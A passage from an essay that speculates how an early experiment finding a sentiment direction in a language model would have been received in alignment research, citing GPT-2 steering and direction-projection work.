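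This would have been a discovery in 2019, because it would have shown that a text-generating network has directions that it uses and that a person can find one with sixty adjectives and some subtraction. The fourth step would have applied Gonen and Goldberg's question to a running model. The experiment would have revealed nothing about refusal, deception or awareness of being tested, or about whether the result would hold in a model a hundred times larger. The result might also have looked weak on real reviews, where the simple direction did poorly even in a bigger, newer model.

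An earlier demonstration on a language model might not have changed much. Plug-and-play models were altering the sentiment of GPT-2's output by the end of 2019, and Liang and colleagues were projecting directions out of GPT-2's representations by 2021, but neither started a trend in alignment research. Posting the same result on the Alignment Forum would probably have reached more alignment researchers, though they would still have had to be persuaded that the sentiment of a model's text about a film was relevant to agents that pursue the wrong goal.
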